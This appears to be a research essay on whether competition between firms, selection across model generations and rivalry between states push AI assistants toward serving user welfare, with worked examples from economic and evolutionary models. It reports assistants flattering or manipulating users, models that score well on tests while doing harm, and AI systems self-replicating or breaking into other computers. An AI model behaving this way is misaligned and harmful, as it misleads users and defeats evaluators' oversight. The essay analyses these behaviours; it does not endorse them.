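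For a firm that charges a flat fee, that looks like a bad bargain. The extra messages raise *cn* and the resentment raises *k*, and both reduce (F − cn)/k. Replika's makers may not have known this, since a week-long product test would count the extra messages but end before the cancellations. They may also have judged that attached customers buy more extras. And what people say about leaving is a poor guide to whether they leave, particularly when leaving means losing someone they think of as a friend. A gentler tactic, such as the selfie, might keep customers talking without provoking them enough to cancel.

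### Two search engines without ads

Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business, co-founded Neeva in 2019 to compete with Google's free search engine by selling search without ads or tracking for about $5 a month. Investors put in more than $77 million. Neeva closed its search engine in 2023, and the data company Snowflake bought the firm. Neeva's founders said that persuading people to pay had been easier than persuading them to try a new search engine. Google paid Apple and others $26.3 billion in 2021 alone to be the default on phones and browsers, and most people never change a default.

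Kagi, which Vladimir Prelovac founded in 2018, has survived with the same basic offer at a higher price. Unlimited searches cost $10 a month. It had about 50,000 paying members by mid-2025, which at that price would bring in $6 million a year, a minute fraction of Google's revenue. Kagi started with little outside money and buys many of its results from other search companies, so it can cover its costs with a tiny share of the market. It credits members for any month in which they don't search, giving up the income other firms get from subscriptions people don't use.

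Neeva had more money and a better-known founder than Kagi, but unlike Kagi, it needed millions of users to justify its investment. An AI firm that trains its own leading models is in Neeva's position, because it has to spend billions however many customers it has. A small firm can instead rent a model from a larger one, as Kagi does for the AI assistant it sells to its members. The small firm can write its own instructions and leave out the ads, but it can't undo the model's training, so it is left with any tendency to flatter that came from another company's users.

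## When competition between firms protects users and when it harms them

Competition is the usual remedy when a firm treats its customers badly. Suppose two equally capable assistants each keep people talking for ten minutes longer than they would want on reflection. If one firm cut the wasted time to nine minutes, it could win every customer. The other would have to cut it to eight, and so on until neither wasted any. Economists have proved a similar result for firms that sell identical products. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2023) describes the conventional wisdom behind competition policy as the idea that firms have to serve their customers because customers can leave.

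More competition also helps users because rivals can cater to different tastes, including those of people who prefer a chatbot that doesn't flatter them. A bad decision by one company, such as OpenAI's release of an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, harms only that company's users, and they can switch to a rival. Competition tends to lower prices too.

But the undercutting argument assumes that customers notice when a firm wastes less of their time and switch to it. If they don't, a firm gains nothing by cutting the wasted time from ten minutes to nine. And if they think a longer conversation means a better assistant, the same competition pushes both firms from ten minutes to eleven.

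### Two platforms and two kinds of user

*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models competition when only some users notice that a platform harms them. The model has two social media platforms, an incumbent and an entrant. Each chooses what share of its feed to fill with harmful content, which makes people worse off but keeps them on the platform for longer. Users see both choices and then join one platform or neither. Aware users join whichever platform makes them better off, and join neither if both would make them worse off. Naive users ignore the harm.

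The model has four main assumptions. Everyone prefers the incumbent when both platforms have the same level of harmful content, though its advantage can be tiny. Harmful content lowers users' true utility, which is positive on a platform with no harmful content and negative on one with only harmful content. Naive users find a platform at least as attractive when it has more harmful content. Finally, people spend more time on a platform when its content is more harmful, and the platform earns more when people spend more time on it.

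Each platform can therefore either limit harmful content and keep the aware users, or give up on them and earn as much as possible from each naive user.

### An illustrative market

Suppose a harmful share of *h* gives users a true utility of 0.6 − *h* at the incumbent and 0.5 − *h* at the entrant. Each person's use is 1 + *h*, revenue is proportional to use, and naive users always join the incumbent. These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's assumptions. The table compares a monopoly by the incumbent with the competitive equilibrium, in which neither platform could earn more by changing its own choice.

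| Aware users | Monopoly: *h* | Monopoly: utility (naive / aware) | Competition: *h* (incumbent / entrant) | Competition: utility (naive / aware) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −0.4 / 0 | 1 / 0.5 | −0.4 / 0 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0 / 0 | no fixed choice | −0.33 / 0.05 on average |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0 / 0 | 0.1 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

When 10% of users are aware, the incumbent earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by showing naive users only harmful content. Keeping the aware users too would mean lowering *h* to 0.6, even without a rival, and earning only 1.6, so it gives them up. The entrant attracts them, but because they have no decent alternative, it raises its own *h* to 0.5. This leaves them no better off than if they had joined neither firm, so competition doesn't change anyone's utility.

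If 60% of users are aware, maximum harm would earn the incumbent only 0.8. The entrant can offer at best a clean feed worth 0.5 to users. The incumbent matches that by setting *h* at 0.1, keeps all its users and earns 1.1. Naive users also get 0.5, because they see the same feed as the aware users whom the incumbent is trying to keep.

At 30%, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the incumbent sets *h* at 1, the entrant can raise its own to 0.5. The incumbent can then win back the aware users by dropping just below 0.6. The platforms keep lowering *h* in response to each other until the incumbent would have to go below 0.4, at which point it earns more by giving up the aware users and returning to 1. In equilibrium both platforms choose at random, and the incumbent picks maximum harm about 87% of the time because competition makes keeping the aware users less profitable. The average user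 gets −0.22, whereas a monopolist would have set *h* at 0.6 to keep everyone, leaving the average user at 0.

Banchio and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when the incumbent's advantage is large enough. Competition makes no difference when very few users are aware, harms users when somewhat more are, and helps them when many are. In the illustrative market, competition lowers average utility when between 20% and about 44% of users are aware. At 45%, average utility jumps from about 0.01 to 0.5. Real platforms don't choose content by lottery, and the researchers interpret the random choices as instability, meaning that a small change in awareness or regulation can tip a platform from very harmful to much safer content.

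### Stronger rivals and better-informed users

Banchio and colleagues find that, for given users and platforms, people are better off in any equilibrium where everyone joins the incumbent than in one where some join the entrant. Everyone stays with the incumbent only if it treats them well enough that the entrant can't attract any of them. Once the aware users have left, the incumbent has no reason to treat the remaining users well. The entrant then has less reason to treat its own users well, because they no longer have a good alternative. The researchers suggest that X may be an example, since some users who were sensitive to harmful content have moved to Threads or Bluesky, leaving X to cater to people who mind it less.

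A stronger entrant also can't help users when few of them are aware. In the 10% case, an entrant worth 0.59 − *h* instead of 0.5 − *h* would raise its harmful share to 0.59, and its customers would still get nothing.

When more users are aware, a stronger entrant can greatly reduce average utility. Suppose 47% are aware, so that everyone starts with a utility of 0.5. If the entrant improves to 0.59 − *h*, the incumbent has to lower *h* to 0.01 to be sure of keeping the aware users. It would then earn 1.01, less than the 1.06 it can earn by giving up on them. The market becomes unstable, and average utility falls to about 0.04. If 60% were aware, the same improvement would raise everyone's utility to 0.59. A regulator who wanted to help the entrant would need to know which side of the threshold the market was on.

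Awareness campaigns reduce harmful content, but if the incumbent's advantage is large, they can also leave the entrant with no customers, as in the 60% case. An entrant with fixed costs would eventually close. The incumbent could then raise *h* from 0.1 to 0.6, and users would lose everything they had gained.

Users would be best off if everyone joined the incumbent and saw no harmful content. This never happens while the incumbent has an advantage, because it can always add a little harmful content without losing any users. If the platforms are equally good and enough users are aware, there is an equilibrium in which neither shows any harmful content.

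The main results still hold if people can join both platforms, benefit from having others on the same one, or underestimate the harmful share instead of ignoring it. In another version, everyone is aware but some users are captive to the incumbent, perhaps because switching is hard or they are afraid of missing out. These captive users have the same effect as naive ones. Making it easier to leave can increase the incumbent's market share, because with fewer captives to exploit, it does better by treating everyone well enough to stay.

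### From feeds to assistants

Banchio and colleagues discuss AI mainly as a cheap source of harmful content. They add that AI could help entrants catch up if data can move between firms, but could strengthen incumbents otherwise. If the model were applied to AI assistants, *h* could stand for flattery, needless follow-up questions or attempts to stop people leaving.

The model's assumptions about use and revenue hold only some of the time. The companion apps' manipulative goodbye messages increased use, but the extra flattery in Conlon and Schwardmann's study didn't make people more likely to want the same chatbot again. Because extra messages cost a firm money when users pay a flat fee, the model fits an assistant with profitable ads better than one that sells subscriptions.

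How many aware users it takes to restrain the incumbent depends on how much use it would give up. If naive users always join the incumbent and revenue is proportional to use, the share of aware users has to exceed

1 − (use at the restrained level) / (use at maximum harm)

In the illustrative market, the threshold is 1 − 1.1/2, or 45%. In the paper's own numerical example, the most harmful feed gets only a third more use than a clean one, and the threshold is about 14%. If the most manipulative version of an assistant got 10% more use than an honest one, the threshold would be at most 9%.

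That is encouraging only if aware users can tell the assistants apart. In the model, users see *h* before they choose, but someone choosing a real assistant can't see how often it will side with them against their spouse. Even a person who knows that flattery is harmful may therefore choose as a naive user would.

Assistants can also adapt to individuals more closely than a shared feed can. In the 60% case, naive users are safe only because they get the same product as aware users. Banchio and colleagues point out that if platforms can sort people into groups, the model applies to each group separately. An assistant with a memory could learn which users object to flattery, be candid with them, and flatter everyone else. Competition would not protect a group with few aware members, even if other groups had many.

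### A rival with no addictive design

The entrant in the illustrative market is as willing to harm its users as the incumbent. If it committed to *h* = 0 instead, it would still attract all the aware users when they make up 10% of the market, and their utility would rise from 0 to 0.5. Its welfare penalty would be a third of its revenue, because each customer's use would drop from 1.5 to 1. If more than 45% of users were aware, the incumbent would match the entrant's offer, and a welfare-maximising entrant could then be protecting everyone in the market while earning nothing because it has no customers.

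Bhargava (2023), in *If It’s Enraging, it is Engaging*, models a rival like this more directly. It charges a fee, has no addictive design, and competes with a free platform that sells its users' attention. Both have equally good content. A share κ of users are drawn to addictive design, while the rest dislike it to varying degrees. For a person whose aversion is *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the utilities are

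Free platform: Q − δa(x − κ)

Fee-charging rival: Q − p

Here *Q* is the value of the content, *a* is how addictive the free platform is, δ is the strength of people's reactions to addictive design, and *p* is the fee. A further parameter, λ, measures how difficult it is to turn addictive design into revenue. If *Q* is high enough for the two to compete for the same users, the equilibrium is

p = λδ(1 + κ)/2

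a = λ(1 + κ)/(1 − κ)

The rival wins half of the users who aren't drawn to addictive design. If the share who are drawn to it, κ, is 20%, the rival gets 40% of the market. Stronger dislike of addictive design lets the rival charge a higher fee but doesn't increase its market share.

Bhargava concludes that the rival also makes the free platform less addictive. The formulas support this only if *Q* is greater than λδ(1 + κ), which is 1.2 when λ and δ are both 1 and κ is 20%. Competition lowers the free platform's addictiveness, *a*, from 2.5 to 1.5 if *Q* is 2, but raises it from 1.25 to 1.5 if *Q* is 1. The increase occurs because the people who most dislike addictive design have left, so the platform has less reason to limit it. Banchio and colleagues found the same effect.

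A market share of 40% is far more than Neeva or Kagi achieved against Google. The model leaves out defaults and habit. It assumes that everyone compares the two platforms and that the rival can afford equally good content, although Bhargava finds that when content is moderately expensive, a platform that sells attention may invest more in it than one that charges fees. Bhargava adds that network effects would weaken the rival, because the free platform starts with more users. He proposes a tax on hours of use to pay for vouchers towards subscription fees.

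Network effects are probably weaker for assistants than for social media, since people don't need their friends to use the same chatbot. A fee-charging assistant may therefore have a better chance of succeeding than a fee-charging social network, provided its developer can afford a competitive model.

### When the providers' biases cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, are much more optimistic. In their model, a user has to choose an action, and several AI providers have information that would help. Each provider cares about what the user does, and may want something other than what is best for the user. Even if no provider is well aligned, the user can do almost as well as with a perfectly aligned AI, as long as the user's utility is close to a weighted mix of the providers' utilities:

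|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

When the user takes action *a* and the state of the world is *y*, provider *i*'s utility is *Uᵢ* and the user's is *u*. The weights *w* are non-negative and add up to 1, *c* is a constant, and ε is the largest error over all actions and states. The weights have to exist, but nobody has to know what they are.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three companies, and each system's utility is the patient's health plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the three utilities is the patient's health plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor picks, so the biases cancel and ε is zero.

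Now suppose the best treatment may be no drug at all. The average still includes a bonus of 0.1 for every drug, but no bonus for prescribing nothing. The smallest possible ε is then 0.05. No choice of weights can remove this bias, because all three companies want the doctor to prescribe something.

To prove this, suppose one provider switched to the advice that a perfectly aligned AI would give. The user would act on it in the same way whichever provider switched. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities wouldn't rise. Since that average tracks the user's utility to within ε, the switch could raise the user's utility by at most 2ε. The user's utility is therefore already within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would provide, or within 0.1 in the second version of the drug example.

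Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the theorem. In one, the user consults every provider, and a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user exactly which action is best. In another, the user reports their beliefs honestly and tends to choose better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. This version requires that what the user knows and what the AI knows overlap, so that neither is useful only in combination with the other. It also adds terms for the user's mistakes and for how imprecisely they estimate the value of each action.

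The estimation error shrinks very slowly as conversations get longer. With two possible actions, the theorem guarantees estimates accurate to within 0.1, with 95% probability, only after about 120 trillion rounds of conversation. This is a worst-case bound, and real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the guarantee is of little practical use.

In the remaining version, the user tries every provider and then deals only with the best, much as an employer might run a trial before signing a contract. The guarantee is again 2ε, and it doesn't depend on how much an aligned AI could teach the user.

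### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is realistic by having a language model judge 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would. They treated its scores as the user's utility and reworded its instructions in 100 ways to create imperfect copies. The best weighted mix of the copies had about half the squared error of the best single copy. When the target was real people's average film ratings, the best mix cut the error by 71% to 75%. In a survey of Americans' opinions, a mix of nine language models came closer to individual people's answers than any single model.

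These tests support the idea that a mix of models can be much better aligned than any single model in it. But they measured average error, while the theorem depends on the largest error. Rewording the instructions also creates models whose biases are more random than those of rival companies' models.

The researchers also simulated small markets with up to six providers, in which the user picked the best one. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts and often better. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's outcome.

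A bigger limitation for AI markets is that the providers in the model want to influence what the user does but don't mind whether the user chooses them. Most AI companies also want people to use their products, and companies that sell ads may all earn more when people stay longer. They share this bias, just as the drug companies share a preference for prescribing something, so competition may not remove it. Competition is much more likely to cancel out a bias towards one company's shopping partners or one owner's politics.

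### One model for everyone or one for each person

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to many users with different aims. They assume that each provider's utility is a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's utility is close to a weighted mix of the providers' parts for that user. If providers can offer each user a different model, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned AI that has the information all the providers share.

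The guarantee can fail if each provider has to offer everyone the same model. Suppose two users both want to know a fact. One provider would like the first user to know it, but cares twice as much about keeping it from the second. The other provider has the same preferences with the users swapped. Since each provider must tell both users or neither, both providers withhold the fact, and the users may get almost none of the benefit of knowing it. If providers could offer each user a different model, each provider would tell the user it wanted to inform, and both users would learn the fact.

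A stricter condition can restore the guarantee for a common model. Each provider's utility must be a weighted mix of the users' utilities, and the providers must be able to reveal what they know, or at least lose little by spending one round of conversation asking who the user is. Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Errors were about 40% larger under the stricter condition. A single new user with different aims can also break the guarantee for a common model for everyone, while the guarantee for personal models survives.

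So personalisation protects users in this theory but can expose them in Banchio and colleagues' social media model. Every user in the sequel can recognise the provider that is best for them, so personal models make providers compete to serve each user individually. Naive users in the social media model can't do this, and they benefit only when a platform has to treat them like everyone else. The memory that AI companies are adding to their assistants could therefore help users who judge assistants well and harm those who don't.

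### When users need one another's data

Competition can also fail to fully protect users when all of them are aware. Jagadeesan and colleagues study two platforms that learn what to recommend by testing recommendations on their users. Each platform chooses a learning algorithm to attract as many users as possible. Each user joins the platform that will give them the best recommendations, and the quality of those recommendations depends on the algorithm and how much data it learns from.

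When platforms compete for a single user, that user gets the best recommendations any available algorithm could provide. With many users, everyone can get stuck with a worse algorithm. Suppose a mediocre algorithm gives everyone a utility of 8 when they all use it. A better one would give everyone 10 if they all moved, but only 7 to someone who moved alone. No one gains by moving first, so everyone stays at 8. The platform would lose its users only if their utility fell below 7. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that when platforms keep their data separate, users' utility can fall anywhere between the best that one user could get alone and the best that all could get together.

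Sharing the data doesn't fully solve the problem. If both platforms learn from everyone, each user would rather join one that sticks to safe recommendations and leave the experiments to other people. Platforms that compete for such users experiment too little. The paper constructs cases with one safe and one risky option where users do worse than the best possible outcome in every equilibrium in which both platforms use the same algorithm.

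AI companies also learn from their users' choices and ratings, so a company with a billion users may keep them even if a smaller rival has a better training method. A new firm that aims at user welfare would face this obstacle even if everyone agreed that its design was better.

Giving platforms more models to choose from may not help users either. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that choose which company's model to offer. In one of its examples, two platforms offer different models, each best for a different half of the users, and average user welfare is 0.85. Adding a third model that does well with everyone leads both platforms to switch to it, which lowers the average slightly, to 0.84.

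### What users need to be able to judge

The optimistic and pessimistic theories agree that competition can protect users when users know what is good for them and the firms are evenly matched. With enough aware users and equally good platforms, Banchio and colleagues' model has an equilibrium with no harmful content, and the user in Collina and colleagues' model gets within 2ε of the ideal.

One step in Collina and colleagues' proof requires that if a provider switches to perfectly aligned advice, the user recognises the improvement and acts on it. A naive user might ignore the change or prefer a provider that flatters them. If so, we can't infer how well the user is doing from the fact that no provider wants to switch. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people use AI systems optimally. One of their theorems allows for mistakes, but only random ones that become less likely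 the more they harm the user. A naive user keeps making the same mistake, so a firm can build a business around exploiting it.

More competition is most likely to help users where they can check the result, as with code or invoices, and least likely to help with advice about a marriage or a friendship. Banchio and colleagues recommend combining measures that help entrants, such as interoperability, with limits on harmful content and efforts to raise awareness, because helping entrants alone may do nothing or even backfire.

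Most people use the same assistant for technical questions and personal advice. But a model can be blunt about a bug and still flatter someone about a quarrel, so programmers who choose candid assistants may not protect people who ask about their marriages. They would if the same training made models candid about both. Competition over coding can even help keep flattering models in use, as when OpenAI kept a sycophantic version of GPT-4o because of its technical skills.

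## Selection among AI systems over many generations

An assistant that attracts users also influences the assistants that developers build next. OpenAI, for example, shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 partly around what users had liked in GPT-4o. Most models of competition between firms leave this out because each firm chooses a design only once. If developers keep copying whatever succeeded in the last round, small advantages compound. An assistant that is less competitive because it serves its users' welfare then needs some other advantage that its rivals don't share, or it will gradually become rarer.

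### Rewards for helpful systems

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask where such an advantage could come from. In their model, a lineage is a family of AI copies with the same weights and infrastructure, and a round is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. Each copy earns resources for making copies in the next round. A self-directed copy uses all its resources for this, while a helpful one (which they call "aligned") gives up a fraction *c* to do something useful for people.

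People reward a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they reward helpfulness. In some rounds a shock, such as a fault in the shared weights, hits the whole lineage at once. Copies then survive only if people restore them or the lineage can restore itself. On average, each copy leaves the following number of copies.

| Type of copy | Ordinary round | Shock |
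|---|---|---|
| Helpful | m(1 − c + sB) | h_A + s·h_H |
| Self-directed | m(1 + (1 − s)B) | h_A + (1 − s)h_H |

Here *m* is the normal number of new copies, *B* is the reward as a fraction of *m*, *h_H* is what people's restoration adds after a shock, and *h_A* is what the lineage can restore without them. Helpful copies do at least as well in an ordinary round if 1 − c + sB ≥ 1 + (1 − s)B, which simplifies to

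(2s − 1)B ≥ c

They also do better after a shock whenever *s* is above ½. Selection therefore favours a lineage whose copies always help, which is the simplest case of Lo and Zhao's Theorem 1. The factor 2s − 1 is people's accuracy on a scale from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect), so the condition is that accuracy times reward is at least equal to the cost.

If the reward is 0.2 and the cost is 0.1, the factor has to be at least 0.5, so people must be right at least 75% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time, the factor is 0.6, and a helpful copy leaves 1.06*m* copies while a self-directed copy leaves 1.04*m*. If they are right 70% of the time, the factor is 0.4 and the two figures swap.

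### Helpfulness as insurance

Even at 70%, some helpful behaviour can survive, because it protects a lineage against shocks. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with a population in which all copies face the same situation in each round. In 80% of rounds, only copies that finish their task can reproduce. In the other 20%, only copies that follow a rule of conduct can. A copy that always finishes its task has the best individual odds, but if every copy did so, the first round that required following the rule would wipe out the lineage. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of copies finish the task and 20% follow the rule.

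In Lo and Zhao's model, the share of helpful behaviour that maximises a lineage's long-run growth when rewards don't cover the cost is

f = p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

where *p* is the chance of a shock and *r* is 2s − 1. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero, and if it gives more than 1, the share is 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second reduces it because people restore some self-directed copies by mistake, and the third because the lineage can restore some copies itself.

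With 70% accuracy, a shock in one round out of fifty and no ability to self-restore, the best share to devote to helping people is about a third. It falls to zero if shocks come only once in a hundred rounds, or if the lineage's own capacity for restoration reaches about 13% of what people provide. If a lineage can also invest in its own backups, it stops helping people once backups give more protection than helping does for the same investment.

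### Who gets the benefit, and who does the rewarding

Helping people gives a lineage no advantage if its rivals benefit equally. Suppose a helpful assistant makes people richer, so they spend 20% more on AI of every kind. The helpful lineage now leaves 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 copies for each one it had, while the self-directed lineage leaves 1.2. The ratio between them is still 0.9, as it would have been without the extra spending. If they start at equal size, the helpful lineage makes up only 26% of the total after ten rounds. Theorem 1 also covers this case. If people reward at random, selection doesn't favour helpfulness, however much good it does.

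Careful rewarding has the same weakness on the human side. Each person must make an effort to tell a helpful system from one that only seems helpful, but everyone benefits if that effort leads developers to build better systems. Suppose careful people are right 90% of the time, and everyone else rewards at random and is right 50% of the time. In the example with a reward of 0.2 and a cost of 0.1, 62.5% of people would have to be careful to reach the required average accuracy of 75%, but any one of them could stop making the effort and hardly affect the outcome.

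Lo and Zhao prove that when people share the benefits of helpful AI equally, selection eliminates careful people. If careful people keep enough of the benefit for themselves, carefulness can spread, but only once enough people are already careful. In the model, people inherit these habits and gain from helpful AI by having more descendants. This is a poor description of how someone chooses a chatbot, but the reasoning still applies if people drop habits that don't benefit them.

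A careful person keeps more of the benefit when choosing an assistant than when rating its answers. Someone who tests three assistants and subscribes to the most candid one gets better advice immediately, but gets almost nothing from giving a flattering answer a thumbs-down, because the rating mostly helps people who will use a later model. People are therefore likely to keep choosing products carefully for longer than they keep rating answers carefully.

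Lo and Zhao also assume that people reward the helpful system at least as often as they would by chance. People may do worse than chance when user welfare is concerned. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested and got it restored, much as people restore a lineage in Lo and Zhao's model, but GPT-4o was sycophantic. If people identified the helpful system only 40% of the time, a helpful copy would leave 0.98*m* copies and a self-directed one 1.12*m*, a wider gap than if people had given no rewards.

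People can also penalise systems they judge to be self-directed, for instance by refusing to deploy them. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces a system's number of copies by 10%, faking helpfulness well enough to fool the evaluators reduces it by 15%, and evaluators misjudge the other systems 10% of the time. A penalty of 30% makes honest helpfulness the best strategy, with 0.873*m* copies against 0.85*m* for the fakers. At 90%, wrongful penalties reduce the honest figure to 0.819*m* and the fakers do better, so a harsh penalty requires very accurate evaluation.

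The speed of selection varies greatly with the difference in growth between lineages. If people reward at random and helping shrinks a lineage by 5% a round relative to its rival, its relative size halves in about 14 rounds, or 3.5 to 14 years if a round lasts three months to a year. In three simulated cases with small differences in growth, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 rounds to get close to its long-run share of helpful behaviour. Even at three months a round, that is at least 150 years, so the long-run shares are a poor guide to the AI systems of the next few decades.

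### Selecting models by their test scores

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studies what happens when developers use tests to choose which models to build on. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a true value, which is how much good it really does. A deceptive belief scores well but does harm. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants, and true value affects selection only through the score.

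If scores and true value are unrelated, a quarter of beliefs are deceptive at the start. Selection raised this share to 35% because it removed beliefs that scored badly and kept deceptive ones, which are harmful but score well. If scores match true value perfectly, no beliefs are deceptive. With a correlation of 0.8, which would be excellent for most tests, about 10% are deceptive at the start, and the number of these that spread varied from run to run.

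Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters (benign, neutral and deceptive) and let models pick up new beliefs at random. Under strong selection, these new beliefs raised test scores by 38%, so a developer who saw only the scores would have reported steady progress, but average true value remained slightly below zero.

Eicher also tried several remedies. Gradually improving the test as a guide to true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Aiming new questions at common deceptive beliefs, without otherwise improving the test, reduced true value. When Eicher combined both remedies with random new beliefs, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 percentage points, true value rose and test scores stayed about the same.

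Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough, and calls the drop in test scores economically destructive. But a better test alone reduced deception. The lower scores would hurt a firm only if customers or investors compared them with a rival's scores on an easier test.

### Twenty agents in a market

Each run of Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market had 20 agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were a reworded version of those given to one of the five most profitable agents.

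One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Agents needed 80% accuracy to break even. At the initial accuracy of 37%, they lost 215 a round on average, but by the last round average accuracy was 94%. The other market charged one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) of output and didn't penalise mistakes. Agents that wrote 309 tokens a round, the initial average, went bankrupt after five rounds. The survivors' descendants wrote about half as much, and accuracy fell to 10%. Their instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

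Rewording the instructions could have changed behaviour without any selection, so the researchers ran a third version in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though with only ten runs this could be chance. The fall to 10% was therefore in the opposite direction to any effect of the rewording. Nobody told the agents how the market paid, and they had no memory or feedback, so they couldn't have been scheming to save money.

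### What the simulations can show about users

Neither simulation includes a user whose welfare could change. In the market that charged for tokens, systems earned money for arithmetic answers that nobody had checked, though anyone with a calculator could have. Few people would knowingly keep buying answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. That market is a reasonable model of selling advice whose quality the buyer can't judge, such as whether to forgive a brother, but a poor model of selling bookkeeping.

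Eicher's simulation makes a similar assumption, since the harm a model does never reduces its number of descendants. Both therefore show what happens when customers are entirely naive, but they can't show how naive real customers are or how quickly real developers would notice a problem and intervene. El and Zou's experiment with sales pitches and election messages came closer to real persuasion, but its audience was also mostly simulated.

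Pilgrim and colleagues show that the market's payment rule can affect what kind of agents emerge. The same model and the same method of copying produced careful agents under one rule and useless ones under the other. They didn't test a market that charged for both mistakes and length, which would be closer to what AI firms face.

### Breeding and natural selection

These studies treat AI development as a form of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich consider the comparison misleading because people choose which systems to build and release. Boudry extends the argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and condenses it in a 2026 commentary in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He argues that control over reproduction is what matters. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system whose coding agents rewrite themselves, people chose the tests that determine which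 new versions are kept. In his view, a drive for self-preservation or dominance would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that many people besides the original developer choose which systems spread. A firm may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may then select for engagement. Boudry quotes this objection in his reply to their paper and accepts it, but answers that people still breed such systems for traits they value. He compares them to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible. He accepts that the harm is real but attributes it to the pursuit of profit rather than to blind evolution.

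Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI development to domestication may answer fears of an AI takeover, but it concedes that selection serves the breeder. They quote Darwin's remark that "Man selects only for his own good", and they warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". The breeder of an AI assistant is usually a firm rather than the user, so selection may not favour user welfare.

Their best counterexample is aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed fiercely. Passengers wanted safety, regulators required it, and a disaster could ruin a company. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. But plane crashes are widely publicised, and harm from an AI assistant can go unnoticed. A user whose assistant slowly talks them out of a friendship may never trace the loss to its advice.

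Deliberate design can make things worse if designers pursue the wrong goal. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares ordinary selection with a process in which AI agents generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. The second process adapts faster when learning works well. If the evaluation is wrong, however, trying more variants brings the system to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as its measured performance improves. In April 2025, OpenAI tested many candidate versions of GPT-4o with people in charge at every step, and still selected the flattering one. People also withdrew that version within days, which natural selection could not have done.

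Some of the dispute is about how long people will remain in charge. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that current systems have no drives of their own, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the line between breeding and open evolution until it has measurable thresholds.

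Boudry's argument also offers some hope for welfare-maximising designs. Breeders with different tastes produced both guard dogs and lapdogs, and buyers with different wishes might likewise keep several kinds of assistant in existence. In the simulated market, however, a single payment rule can work strongly against this. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every surviving agent descended from one founder. In the market that fined mistakes, an average of about five founders still had descendants at the end.

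## Whether states that govern for welfare lose to states that govern for control

A government can change which AI products are profitable, for instance by banning assistants that manipulate users who try to quit. But governments also compete with each other. If a country's rules cost its AI firms money, the firms may move abroad, and a government that fears this may never make the rules.

A state that spends on its citizens' welfare, and lets them criticise and replace their rulers, could lose to a more controlling state in four ways. Its tax base could grow more slowly. Capital and skilled people could leave for places with lower taxes or looser rules. Its army could fall behind. Its rulers could lose office, a danger that comes mostly from inside the country. A state that loses will usually survive but change its policies.

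States that govern for control sometimes protect users from products designed to maximise engagement. In 2021, China limited under-18s to three hours of online games a week, a far stricter limit than any in Europe or America.

### Why states look after their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states treat their citizens fairly well partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and police. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocrats invested in education, and two generations later both were democracies. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people can refuse orders.

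AI could remove each of these needs. If AI systems produce most of the output, the state will get most of its taxes from the firms that own them. If drones and surveillance software replace soldiers and police, nobody is left to refuse orders, and the state can stop protests before they grow. Citizens might keep the vote and live comfortably for a long time, but the government would lose little by taking away their rights.

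Countries that keep people in the roles the state depends on may fall behind countries that replace them with AI, which makes replacement harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful economies could end up in the states whose people have the least power. Redistribution would prevent poverty, but people would be dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

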